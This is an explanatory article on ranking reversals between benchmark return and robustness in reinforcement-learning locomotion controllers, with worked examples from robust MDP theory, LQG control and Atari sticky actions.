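# Ranking reversals between benchmark return and robustness in control algorithms

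## How control algorithms are ranked, and what counts as a reversal

Researchers usually test control algorithms for walking, running and hopping robots on a small set of standard simulated tasks and rank them by score. A ranking reversal occurs when algorithm A scores above algorithm B in the undisturbed simulator but below it once someone pushes the robot, disturbs its sensors, changes its physics or moves the controller to a physical machine. How often this happens matters to anyone who uses a benchmark table to predict which method will work on a robot.

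### Reinforcement learning and the standard tasks

Most of these algorithms use reinforcement learning, which produces a controller by trial and error. The controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what the robot senses, such as joint angles and velocities, to motor commands. A simulator computes how the body responds, and a hand-written reward function assigns a number to each time step. The sum of those numbers over an episode is the return. During training, the algorithm runs the policy in the simulator, often for millions of steps, and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the return. The policy starts with random parameters and tries out random commands as it trains. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, so running an algorithm with five seeds produces five different policies.

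The usual tasks come from *Gymnasium* (2024), an open-source library that gives algorithms and tasks a common interface, and run on the MuJoCo physics engine. Hopper is the simplest of the four that recur in this literature. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page in the library's documentation describes a one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds and earns one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a very small penalty for large motor commands. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode would score about 1,000 points, and the listed reward threshold of 3,800 corresponds to an average speed of roughly 2.8 metres per second.

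| Task | Body | What each step pays | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, 3 motors, moves in a plane | 1 point for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus control cost | Torso below 0.7 m, or tilt beyond 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | Two legs, 6 motors, moves in a plane | As Hopper | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 radian |
| HalfCheetah | Front and back leg, 6 motors, moves in a plane | Forward speed minus control cost | Nothing |
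| Ant | Four legs, 8 motors, moves in three dimensions | As Hopper, minus a charge for hard contacts | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m |

The rules for ending an episode affect how much a disturbance lowers the score. If a push topples Hopper halfway through, it loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, never terminates, so the same stumble only reduces its speed. Ant is more forgiving than Hopper because it has a wide range of permitted heights and no limit on tilt, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. None of the four tasks directly rewards recovering from a disturbance, and training includes almost no disturbances. In Hopper, the documented randomness is a shift of at most 0.005 in each starting position and velocity. The score also doesn't distinguish a policy that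 runs well from one that exploits errors in the simulated physics.

Even the nominal simulator has changed. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page records that versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and that version 5 set both to 1.9. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic, yet hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, and TD3 and SAC can now solve even the hardest tasks.

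### The algorithms and their scores

Most of the comparisons use those two algorithms and three others. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a critic, a network that estimates the return that will follow a given command, and shifts the policy towards commands with high estimates. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC (soft actor-critic) also uses critics but adds a bonus for random commands, which keeps the policy exploring. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects new episodes with the current policy and improves that policy in small, bounded steps. TD-MPC2 learns a model of how the robot responds to commands and uses it to plan a short way ahead before each move.

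The traditional score is the average total reward per episode, as Packer, Gao and colleagues noted in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Researchers train an algorithm with several random seeds, run each trained policy for a number of episodes, and average the total rewards. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning methods with a shared set of tests, uses five seeds and runs 20 episodes per seed in each condition, so each score is an average over 100 episodes.

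Returns on different tasks have different scales, so a table that covers several tasks needs a conversion. Chen and colleagues use

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the average return and the two anchors are fixed for each task. On Hopper the anchors are −20.27, the return of random commands, and 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy. The motionless Hopper with its 1,000 points would score about 31. Within one task this conversion cannot alter the order of two algorithms, but in an average over tasks the choice of anchors decides how much each task counts. *RE-SAC* (2026) avoids anchors by ranking the algorithms separately for each combination of task and perturbation and then averaging the ranks, which throws away the margins. In its sweep over body mass, inertia and joint damping, an algorithm called BAC had the best average rank while RE-SAC won every comparison on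 Ant. An overall winner can thus be the wrong choice for a particular robot.

### Kinds of perturbation

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, sort perturbations by where they enter the loop between robot and controller: in what the policy observes, in the command on its way to the motors, or in the environment itself. Any of these can be random. They can also be adversarial, which means that a search procedure picks the most damaging disturbance within a set limit. The settings that Chen and colleagues apply to Hopper give an idea of the sizes involved:

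- **Pushes:** 60 newtons on the torso for about a tenth of a second, every two seconds, forwards or backwards at random.
- **Sensor noise:** random errors on each reading, with a spread of one tenth of that reading's normal variation.
- **Action noise:** random errors with a spread of 0.1 on commands that run from −1 to 1.
- **Changed physics:** gravity, body morphology or motor strength multiplied by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4.
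- **Delay:** each command arrives one control step, or 8 milliseconds, late.

Changes to mass and friction count as changed physics. Packer and colleagues varied the density of Hopper's torso from its default of 1,000 to between 750 and 1,250, and in a harsher test to as little as 500 or as much as 1,500. They varied joint friction, 0.8 by default, from 0.5 to 1.1, and in the harsher test to as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.4. They chose these ranges by hand so that a policy trained only on the default values would struggle in the milder test and fail in the harsher one. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it makes the size of the drop in performance depend a good deal on the ranges they chose.

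There is also no common scale for comparing a push in newtons with a percentage change in gravity. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the task, the type of disturbance and the specific perturbation, so anyone claiming that A is more robust than B needs to specify the perturbation and its range.

### From a curve to a reversal

The fullest description of a policy's robustness is a curve of its average return against the size of the perturbation. Write J(π, δ) for the average return of policy π under a perturbation of size δ, so that J(π, 0) is the nominal return. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) plots these curves for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, with adversarial changes to the motor commands at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. Near the top of that range, stronger perturbations make little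 difference, probably because the return has already fallen about as far as it can. Rankings at those strengths are a poor measure of control, since they compare robots that have all fallen over.

Policies A and B undergo a ranking reversal at size δ when

J(A, 0) > J(B, 0) and J(A, δ) < J(B, δ).

A drop is a weaker and far more common event than a reversal. It concerns one policy and requires only that J(A, δ) < J(A, 0). A reversal requires A's loss to exceed B's by more than A's original lead. *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) makes the same distinction for robot swarms, noting that moving from simulation to reality does not affect all controllers equally and using the term "rank inversion" for a change of order. Large drops can leave the order unchanged. In *H2RBench* (2026), a comparison of robot-arm methods in simulation and on hardware,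 success rates shifted moderately in several cases while the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The definition also requires the same measure throughout, so a controller that leads on one measure and trails on another does not count as a reversal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports a "dramatic shift in performance rankings" after noise and disturbances were added to a tracking task. But a classical controller kept the lowest tracking error, while TD3 was best on control effort and smoothness.

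In a hypothetical example, policy A scores 5,000 points with no push and loses 600 points per unit of push. Policy B scores 4,000 and loses 200 per unit, and policy C scores 4,500 and loses 700 per unit.

| Push (units) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 3,800 | 3,600 | 3,100 | A, B, C |
| 2.5 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 2,750 | A and B level, then C |
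| 4 | 2,600 | 3,200 | 1,700 | B, A, C |

A starts 1,000 points ahead of B and loses 400 points of that lead with each unit, so B overtakes A at 2.5 units. B overtakes C at one unit. C starts behind A and falls more steeply, so the gap between them widens and they never change places. Someone who looked only at slopes would correctly call C the most fragile of the three, but might wrongly expect a reversal between C and A. A test that stopped at two units would miss the reversal between A and B.

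With more than a handful of algorithms it helps to have one number for how far two orders agree. Kendall's rank correlation takes every pair of algorithms and checks whether both orders place them the same way round. With n algorithms, c pairs that agree and d that disagree,

τ = (c − d) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Between zero and four units of push, the pair A–C keeps its order while A–B and B–C flip, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. With three algorithms, τ can take only four values. It also gives a flip between policies with nearly equal returns the same weight as a flip between policies 2,000 points apart.

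Some robotics papers instead report Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences in rank and gives −0.5 for the same example. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) used it to compare the rankings of five robot-arm models in a simulator and on a real robot. The correlation was 0.40 with the simulator as released and 0.97 after repairs to its contact physics. Kendall's coefficient for the released simulator is also 0.4, because seven of the ten pairs agree and three disagree. All three disagreements involve one model, which came first in simulation and fourth on the robot. The physical ranking is somewhat uncertain, since it rests on 30 trials per model and two of the neighbouring pairs differed by only one success.

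### Shorter summaries of the curve

Few papers have room for whole curves, so most report a summary figure, and the choice of figure can change the ranking. In the constructed example, A still has the highest average return over all pushes from zero to four units, with 3,800 against 3,600 for B and 3,100 for C. But B has the highest worst-case return over the same range, at 3,200. The average is a suitable measure if the robot meets every size of push equally often, but the worst case is more suitable if it must not fail.

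In robust control theory, Chen and colleagues define the worst case as the lowest expected return over a set of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set. The robust policy is the one that maximizes this lowest return. In experiments, researchers can only take the minimum over the conditions they tested, so the measured worst case may look better than the true one.

Another common measure is the share of nominal return that a policy keeps, J(π, δ)/J(π, 0). It is useful for comparing the effects of different disturbances on a single policy. Chen and colleagues report that a robot-arm policy kept 0.95 of its performance under their largest change in gravity and 0.33 under their strongest image blur. The measure can mislead when used to compare policies. At one unit of push, A keeps 88 per cent of its return and B keeps 95 per cent, but A's return is still higher, at 4,400 points to B's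 3,800. A ranking by share kept would place B first at any push above zero because B is less sensitive, even where A has the higher return.

### Two policies or two algorithms

So far A and B have been single policies, finished controllers that are each tested twice. Benchmark tables rank algorithms instead. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) stresses that a benchmark exists to test a method of obtaining policies, and that nobody needs the particular Hopper controller the method produces. For algorithms, the J in the definition has to be an average over training runs as well as over episodes.

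One kind of reversal can occur without the other. Suppose all of algorithm A's policies score 5,000 without perturbation, but at four units of push half of them score 4,000 and the other half 1,200. Their average is 2,600, below the 3,200 that every policy from algorithm B scores, so the algorithms have reversed. An engineer who can test several of A's policies and keep a good one would still do better with A. A study that trains each algorithm once tests only one of A's policies, so its result depends on which one it happened to get.

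Packer and colleagues' results include a reversal in average success rate between A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and EPOpt-PPO, which trains PPO on the worst-performing fraction of a range of simulated bodies. Averaged over six tasks, two of them locomotion, EPOpt-PPO succeeded in 85.4 per cent of episodes under default conditions and A2C in 78.1 per cent. When the test physics lay outside what the policies had trained on, A2C succeeded in 63.7 per cent and EPOpt-PPO in 59.3 per cent. The spreads over five runs overlap in both conditions, so differences between seeds may account for the reversal.

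Voelcker and colleagues, using 30 seeds per algorithm, found that the ranking of SAC against MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that learn a model of the dynamics, changed between two versions of the Hopper task. On the Gymnasium Hopper, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the Hopper from Google DeepMind's Control Suite, they earned no reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. The second Hopper has an extra joint, a different reward and no early ending after a fall, though removing the early ending from the first version did not reproduce the whole effect. Each algorithm was trained from scratch on each Hopper, so the experiment tested how well a ranking of algorithms carries over to a similar task. It did not test how any of the trained policies would cope with a push.

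## Theory of the tradeoff between peak return and robustness

A policy with a high nominal return can do badly under perturbation because it runs close to a physical limit that the perturbation moves, or because part of its score came from errors in the simulator. A small constructed example shows that running close to a limit makes a policy vulnerable to perturbation even when the simulator is perfectly accurate.

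### A runner on a slippery floor

Suppose a runner picks one speed and earns that speed as its reward. If the speed exceeds a limit set by the floor's friction, the runner falls and earns 0. The limit is 10 on a normal floor and 8 on a slippery one. A runner at speed 9.9 beats a runner at speed 8 on the normal floor, 9.9 to 8, but loses on the slippery floor, 0 to 8.

If the floor is slippery a fraction p of the time, the fast runner averages 9.9(1 − p), while the slow runner earns 8 on either floor. The averages are equal at p = 1.9/9.9, or about 19 per cent. The fast runner is the better choice for anyone who expects slippery floors less often than that. The simulator models a normal floor correctly, and its ranking is right for that floor.

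The reward climbs steadily up to the limit, then drops to zero, so a procedure that maximizes nominal reward ends up at that limit. Hopper's reward has a similar shape, because faster hopping increases the reward until a fall ends the episode. The example also depends on the runner not knowing which floor it is on. With a friction sensor, it could avoid the tradeoff by running at 10 on the normal floor and 8 on the slippery one.

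### Robust Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting for this problem is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step control. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state. For a walking robot, the state is the position and velocity of every joint, and P is the physics. The theory usually discounts later rewards, so the return of policy π is

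J(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

with γ slightly below 1. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model P with an uncertainty set U. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) builds this set around the nominal dynamics P₀ by including, for each state and action, every next-state distribution within a fixed distance of the nominal one. W(π) denotes the worst-case return of π over U.

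Let π₀ be the policy with the highest nominal return and π_R the policy with the highest worst-case return. It follows from the definitions that

J(π₀, P₀) ≥ J(π_R, P₀) and W(π_R) ≥ W(π₀).

No policy has a higher nominal return than π₀, and no policy has a higher worst-case return W than π_R. If π₀ has a strictly higher nominal return than π_R, and π_R has a strictly higher worst-case return than π₀, their ranking reverses between the two measures. It also reverses under at least one single perturbation. Under the dynamics P′ where π₀ does worst, π₀ earns W(π₀), while π_R earns at least W(π_R), which is more.

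Since U contains P₀, a policy's worst-case return is never above its nominal return, and the four numbers line up:

W(π₀) ≤ W(π_R) ≤ J(π_R, P₀) ≤ J(π₀, P₀).

If a runner can choose any fixed speed, the four values are 0, 8, 8 and 10. The inequalities don't require either difference to be positive. Both are zero if a single policy is optimal in both senses, so a robust problem doesn't always involve a tradeoff.

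Finding π_R takes a modified version of a standard calculation. The value V(s) of a state is the best return obtainable from it, and the robust version satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where p ranges over the permitted distributions for that state and action. Starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the answer. The method relies on an assumption called rectangularity: the choice of dynamics in one state places no restriction on the choice in another. On an uncertain floor, that would let the friction change between footsteps, each time to the most damaging value. Real floors are more often slippery all over or not at all, so a rectangular worst case tends to be too pessimistic. Without some such restriction on the set, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case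 in reasonable time. Robust training methods for neural-network policies only approximate π_R.

### How large the differences are

Panaganti and Kalathil prove that the worst-case difference can be large in a particular sense. There is a robust decision process with only two possible dynamics in which

W(π₀) ≤ W(π_R) − c/(1 − γ)

for a positive constant c. Returns themselves grow no faster than 1/(1 − γ), so they conclude that a nominally optimal policy can be as bad in the worst case as an arbitrary one, up to a constant factor.

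The proof uses a process with two states, 0 and 1, and two moves, left and right. Moving right from state 0 gives a reward of −100γ/99 and leads to state 1, where moving right gives a reward of 1. Under the nominal dynamics, moving right in state 1 keeps the agent there, so it can collect that reward repeatedly. Under the alternative dynamics, moving right in state 1 returns the agent to state 0, where it must take the negative reward again to get back. Moving left in state 0 keeps the agent there and gives no reward under both dynamics.

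With γ = 0.99, the entry penalty is exactly 1. A policy that always moves right earns 98 under the nominal dynamics. Under the alternative dynamics, it incurs the penalty of 1, receives a reward worth 0.99 after discounting on the next step, and repeats this cycle for ever, for a total of about −0.5. The robust policy stays put and earns 0 in both cases, so it gives up 98 points of nominal return to avoid losing about half a point. Always moving right has the higher average return unless the probability of the alternative dynamics is above 99.5 per cent.

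Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem describes how the gap scales with the time horizon, but the constant in the proof is only γ/198, so the theorem is weak evidence that the gap is large in practice. The slippery floor example is much harsher. If the runner earns its reward at every step, with the top speed rescaled to 1, running at the limit loses 0.8/(1 − γ) in the worst case, and running slowly loses 0.2/(1 − γ) under nominal conditions.

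Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, calculated both differences for two small problems. In one, a machine wears out in eight stages and an operator decides when to repair it. In the other, a doctor chooses drug doses for a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. They scaled the returns so that the nominal optimum earns 100, then let each transition probability shift by up to 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09, with the worst shift chosen separately for each state. The smallest and largest shifts gave these results:

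| Problem | Largest shift | Nominal optimum, worst case | Robust policy, nominal | Robust policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 91.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 85.5 | 97.8 | 86.6 |
| Healthcare | 0.05 | 45.8 | 91.5 | 52.1 |
| Healthcare | 0.09 | 31.5 | 89.6 | 38.7 |

In every row, the ranking by nominal return reverses in the worst case. For the machine, the robust policy loses 0.7 to 2.2 points of nominal return and gains at most 1.2 points in the worst case. For the patient, it loses 8.5 to 10.4 points and gains 6.3 to 7.2. In both problems, and at all three sizes of shift, the robust policy loses more nominal return than it gains in the worst case. That tradeoff can still be worthwhile if a very low return is unacceptable.

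These figures depend heavily on the shape of the uncertainty set. Goyal and Grand-Clement also tried a less pessimistic set, in which a few common factors drive the transition probabilities in all states, as a patient's genetics might. For the machine, the robust policy was then identical to the nominal optimum, so there was no tradeoff. They also drew 10,000 random changes of up to 0.09 in each transition probability. The nominal optimum averaged 97.6 on these, and the policy built for the pessimistic set averaged 95.8. The reversal for the machine occurs under the worst shift but not on average, so a robustness test that samples perturbations at random would not have detected it.

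### The policies in between

The nominal optimum and the robust optimum are the two ends of a range. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. In 2006 Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to compute the whole front when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. They maximize the weighted sum

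λ · J(π, P₀) + (1 − λ) · W(π)

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. Each policy on the front maximizes this sum for some λ, so sweeping through the weights misses nothing. The sweep is also cheap in practice. The problem is a linear programme, whose best solution stays the same over a stretch of weights and then jumps to a neighbouring one, so an algorithm can step from one solution to the next.

Their example is another maintenance problem, with costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, about 16.8, had a worst-case cost of about 29.3. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost, about 25.7, had a nominal cost of about 18.8. Moving from the first policy to the second, which are the two ends of the front, raises the nominal cost by 12 per cent and lowers the worst-case cost by 12 per cent. A designer who sees the whole front can choose a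 policy between them, an option that a pure worst-case method doesn't offer.

However, the method fails when the transition probabilities change, as they do with pushes, friction and changes in mass. Xu and Mannor give a counterexample in which the best policy depends on how the process reached its current state. The process starts by moving to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 2 nominally leads to a reward of 10, but in the worst case it leads to state 5. State 3 always leads to state 5. In state 5, the policy chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 5 and a risky one that gives 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case.

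If the nominal and worst-case returns have equal weight, the best action in state 5 depends on the previous state. After state 3, the risky action contributes 8 + 4 = 12 and the safe one 5 + 5 = 10. After state 2, the nominal return is 10 whatever the policy would do in state 5, so only the worst-case return matters, and the safe action is better by 5 to 4. One interpretation is that reaching state 5 from state 2 is evidence about the actual dynamics, since it cannot happen under the nominal ones, just as a slip of a robot's foot is evidence about the floor.

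*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), contains an example where the benefit of memory can be calculated. There are two possible worlds and two actions, and the discount factor is 1/2. In world 1, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while action 2 does nothing. In world 2, action 2 gives a reward of 4 and ends the process, while action 1 does nothing. A policy without memory has to use the same action probabilities at every step, and its best worst-case return is about 0.93. A policy with memory can try action 1 and, if the process continues, switch to action 2. Its return is 1 in world 1 and 2 in world 2, so it does better than the best memoryless policy in both worlds.

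Part of an apparent tradeoff can therefore come from the kind of policy being tested. Many benchmark policies respond only to the current observation, and the best combinations of return and robustness they can achieve may be well below what a policy with memory could reach.

### Optimal linear controllers without safety margins

Control engineers met a similar problem decades before deep reinforcement learning. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the robot's dynamics are linear, the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the motor commands. There is an exact formula for the controller with the lowest average cost. This controller uses a filter to estimate the state from noisy readings, then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains.

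If the controller can observe the whole state without noise, the optimal rule comes with a guarantee: for a system with one motor, it remains stable if the motor is up to twice as weak as assumed, or stronger by any factor. John Doyle asked in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) whether a guarantee survives once the controller has to rely on the filter. The whole abstract reads "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

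dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w, y = x₁ + v.

Here u is the motor command, w a random disturbance, and y the only sensor reading, with noise v. The motor strength m is 1 in the model from which the engineer designs the controller. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller applies a gain f to the sum of the two estimates, and its filter corrects both estimates with a gain d. If σ is the intensity of the disturbance and the sensor noise has intensity 1, the gains are

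f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The system becomes unstable once (m − 1)·f·d exceeds 1. With q = σ = 60, the gains f and d are both 10, so a motor more than 1 per cent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 9,600, both gains are 100 and the tolerance falls to 0.01 per cent. Because the tolerance keeps shrinking as the gains grow, no fixed margin holds for all such problems.

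For q = σ = 60, a ranking reversal can be calculated exactly, without any training. At nominal motor strength, the optimal controller has an average cost of 8,000, while a more cautious controller with both gains set to 6 has an average cost of 11,700. But the cautious controller tolerates a motor up to 2.8 per cent too strong, whereas the optimal controller's state grows without limit at 2 per cent. If the controller could observe both state variables directly, a gain of 10 would be stable for any motor strength above 0.2. The fragility comes from combining aggressive control with a state estimate based on the wrong motor strength.

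Doyle's example shows that optimality under random noise, even when the noise is part of the model, gives no general protection against an error in the dynamics, although the example is deliberately awkward and a walking robot isn't a linear system. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), by Lee, Zhang and colleagues, quantifies the tradeoff. It considers disturbances with a random part and a limited worst-case part, and bounds how much nominal performance a controller loses by preparing for the worst-case part. The bounds depend on properties of the system such as its controllability, which describes how easily the motor can steer the state. The loss therefore depends partly on the robot and the task, and a better algorithm cannot remove all of it.

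### When part of the score is simulator error

So far every policy has earned its nominal return honestly. Now suppose that the score X of a trained policy is the sum of its true quality T, meaning the return it would earn on the intended physical task, and an error E that exists only in this simulator. A policy might gain from a foot that passes slightly into the floor, for example. Let true quality vary among policies with mean μ and variance τ², and let the error have mean 0 and variance s² and be independent of T. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of a policy that scored x is

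E[T | X = x] = μ + k(x − μ), with k = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The factor k is the covariance of T and X, τ², divided by the variance of X, τ² + s². It lies between 0 and 1 and pulls every score towards the mean. A high score is probably high partly because its error was favourable, and the larger the errors, the more of its excess over the mean one should discount.

If k is the same for all algorithms, shrinking the scores reduces the gaps but keeps the order, so a reversal requires different values of k. Suppose the mean score is 100. Algorithm A scores 110 and has k = 0.3, so its expected true quality is 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 103. Algorithm B scores 106 and has k = 0.8, so its expected true quality is 100 + 0.8 × 6 = 104.8, which puts it ahead of A. When both scores are above the mean and A has the higher score, the order flips if A's k divided by B's k (0.3/0.8 = 0.375) is smaller than B's lead over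 the mean divided by A's lead (6/10 = 0.6).

The shrunken scores are expected values, so the policy with the higher score may not be the better one. If true quality has a standard deviation of 5, these factors correspond to simulator errors with standard deviations of about 7.6 for A and 2.5 for B. B is then the better choice, but the chance that it is truly better is only about 65 per cent.

An algorithm could have a low k if it searches very hard among policies flexible enough to use every quirk of the simulator. Swarm-robotics researchers sometimes restrict the design of their controllers for this reason. Researchers must measure k by testing policies outside the simulator in which they trained, because benchmark tables don't show it. Assuming that the top-ranked algorithm has a low k would be circular.

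The derivation is closely related to the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If someone estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to fall short of that estimate, because picking the maximum favours options with lucky errors. Suppose that ten policies all have a true quality of 100 and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. The top score will average about 107.7, although the winner is no better than the rest. This bias in the winner's score doesn't by itself mean that another option is better, and picking the highest estimate is still the right choice if all the estimates are equally reliable.

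Muratore, Treede and colleagues applied the same reasoning to robot training in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (2018). Suppose that an algorithm trains on n simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. Write Ĵₙ(π) for a policy's average return on those n simulators and J̄(π) for its average over all possible parameters. The simulation optimisation bias is

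E[max over π of Ĵₙ(π)] − max over π of J̄(π).

The bias cannot be negative. For any fixed policy, the maximum of Ĵₙ is at least as large as that policy's own Ĵₙ, whose expectation is J̄(π). Applying this to the policy with the highest J̄ gives the result. The bias shrinks as n grows, because the peculiarities of any one simulator have less effect on Ĵₙ. A standard benchmark has n = 1. The argument applies to a physical robot only if the robot resembles a draw from the same range of parameters. If every simulator in the range has the same faulty contact model, increasing n doesn't correct the fault.

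### Policies below the front

Most of these results concern optimal policies, but the policies in a benchmark table come from training runs that stopped short of the optimum. Peak return and robustness trade off only on the Pareto front, where improving one means giving up some of the other. Among runners with a fixed speed, only speeds 8 and 10 are on the front. A runner at speed 7 can speed up to 8 and earn more on both floors. A runner at speed 9.9 is just off the front, because speed 10 earns more on the normal floor and the same 0 on the slippery one. If algorithm A produces a runner at speed 8 and algorithm B produces one at speed 7, A ranks higher on both floors, so there is no reversal.

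Optimizing for the worst case doesn't guarantee a policy on the front either. Grand-Clément proves that, for a finite list of possible worlds and under mild technical conditions, at least one policy with the best worst-case return is on the front, but others may not be. In the example with two worlds, a policy that earns 1 in both worlds achieves the best worst-case return of 1. The policy that tries action 1 and then action 2 has the same worst-case return but earns 2 in world 2.

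*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which every policy is optimal in the worst case. A robot starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. Action 1 succeeds with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action ever succeeds and every policy has a return of 0. But always choosing action 2 is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, its return is about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always choosing action 1.

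They call a policy "best-effort" if no other policy does at least as well under all dynamics in the uncertainty set and strictly better under some. They prove that if the uncertainty set is rectangular from state to state, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than the standard robust method. A severe worst case can therefore hide real differences between algorithms, just as a push that topples every robot does.

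How often reversals occur among ordinary trained policies depends on how these policies differ from one another. As a simple model, let c be a policy's general competence and t the extent to which it trades robustness for speed, so that

nominal return = c + t and perturbed return = c − t.

If c and t vary independently across policies, with variances C and D, the correlation between the two returns is (C − D)/(C + D). When the standard deviation of competence is twice that of the tradeoff, the correlation is 0.6. With normal distributions, Kendall's τ is then about 0.41, and about 30 per cent of policy pairs reverse order. When the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation is zero and half of all pairs reverse order. When nearly all the variation is in competence, the nominal ranking predicts the perturbed one well, even though every policy on the front faces a tradeoff. The theory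 doesn't determine the ratio of C to D, which depends on the algorithms, the task and the perturbation and has to be measured experimentally.

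## What controllers without feedback reveal about benchmark scores

One way to find out how much a benchmark score depends on reacting to the robot is to test an open-loop controller, whose commands depend only on time and not on sensor readings. In a fully deterministic simulator with a fixed starting state, a policy that adds no randomness of its own produces the same commands in every episode, so an open-loop controller that plays them back earns the same return. The best open-loop return in this setting therefore equals the best return of any policy.

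Feedback helps only when something varies between episodes. In Hopper, only the starting state varies, by a small random shift, and how much that shift matters depends on how fast small differences grow. If Hopper's tilt doubled every tenth of a second, the largest initial error, 0.005 radians, would exceed the 0.2-radian limit in just over half a second. If the body's motion damped small errors, the same shift would hardly affect the return.

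### The Brute and sticky actions

Researchers ran into this problem with video games before they studied it in locomotion. The Arcade Learning Environment connects learning algorithms to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console with no source of randomness. Each game began in the same state, and the same joystick inputs always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this determinism.

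The Brute builds a tree of histories, where a history is the full record of actions and screens since the start of the game. For each action it has tried at a given point, the tree stores the reward and the history that followed. One try is enough because the game is deterministic. The algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the best total available from each point. It follows the best path found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Since the past actions determine the screens, the Brute is in effect memorising a sequence of inputs.

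Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions. If the player chooses action a at time t, the emulator executes

A_t = a with probability 0.75, and A_t = A_{t−1} with probability 0.25.

A new action therefore takes effect a third of a frame late on average. This matters little to a player that watches the screen, but the delays add up over a memorised sequence. The chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

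Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two algorithms that choose actions from the screen. Sarsa(λ) estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of hand-designed screen features, and DQN (deep Q-network) estimates it with a neural network. All three trained for 50 million frames on each of five games, once without sticky actions and once with them. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes of training in both conditions.

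| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score and fell from first place to last, while Sarsa lost 18 per cent and DQN 11 per cent. The Brute also fell from first to last in Space Invaders. Sarsa and DQN swapped places there too, although Sarsa's original lead of 50 points was smaller than its spread of 86 between training runs. In Beam Rider, the Brute lost 62 per cent, but it had already ranked last, and first place did not change.

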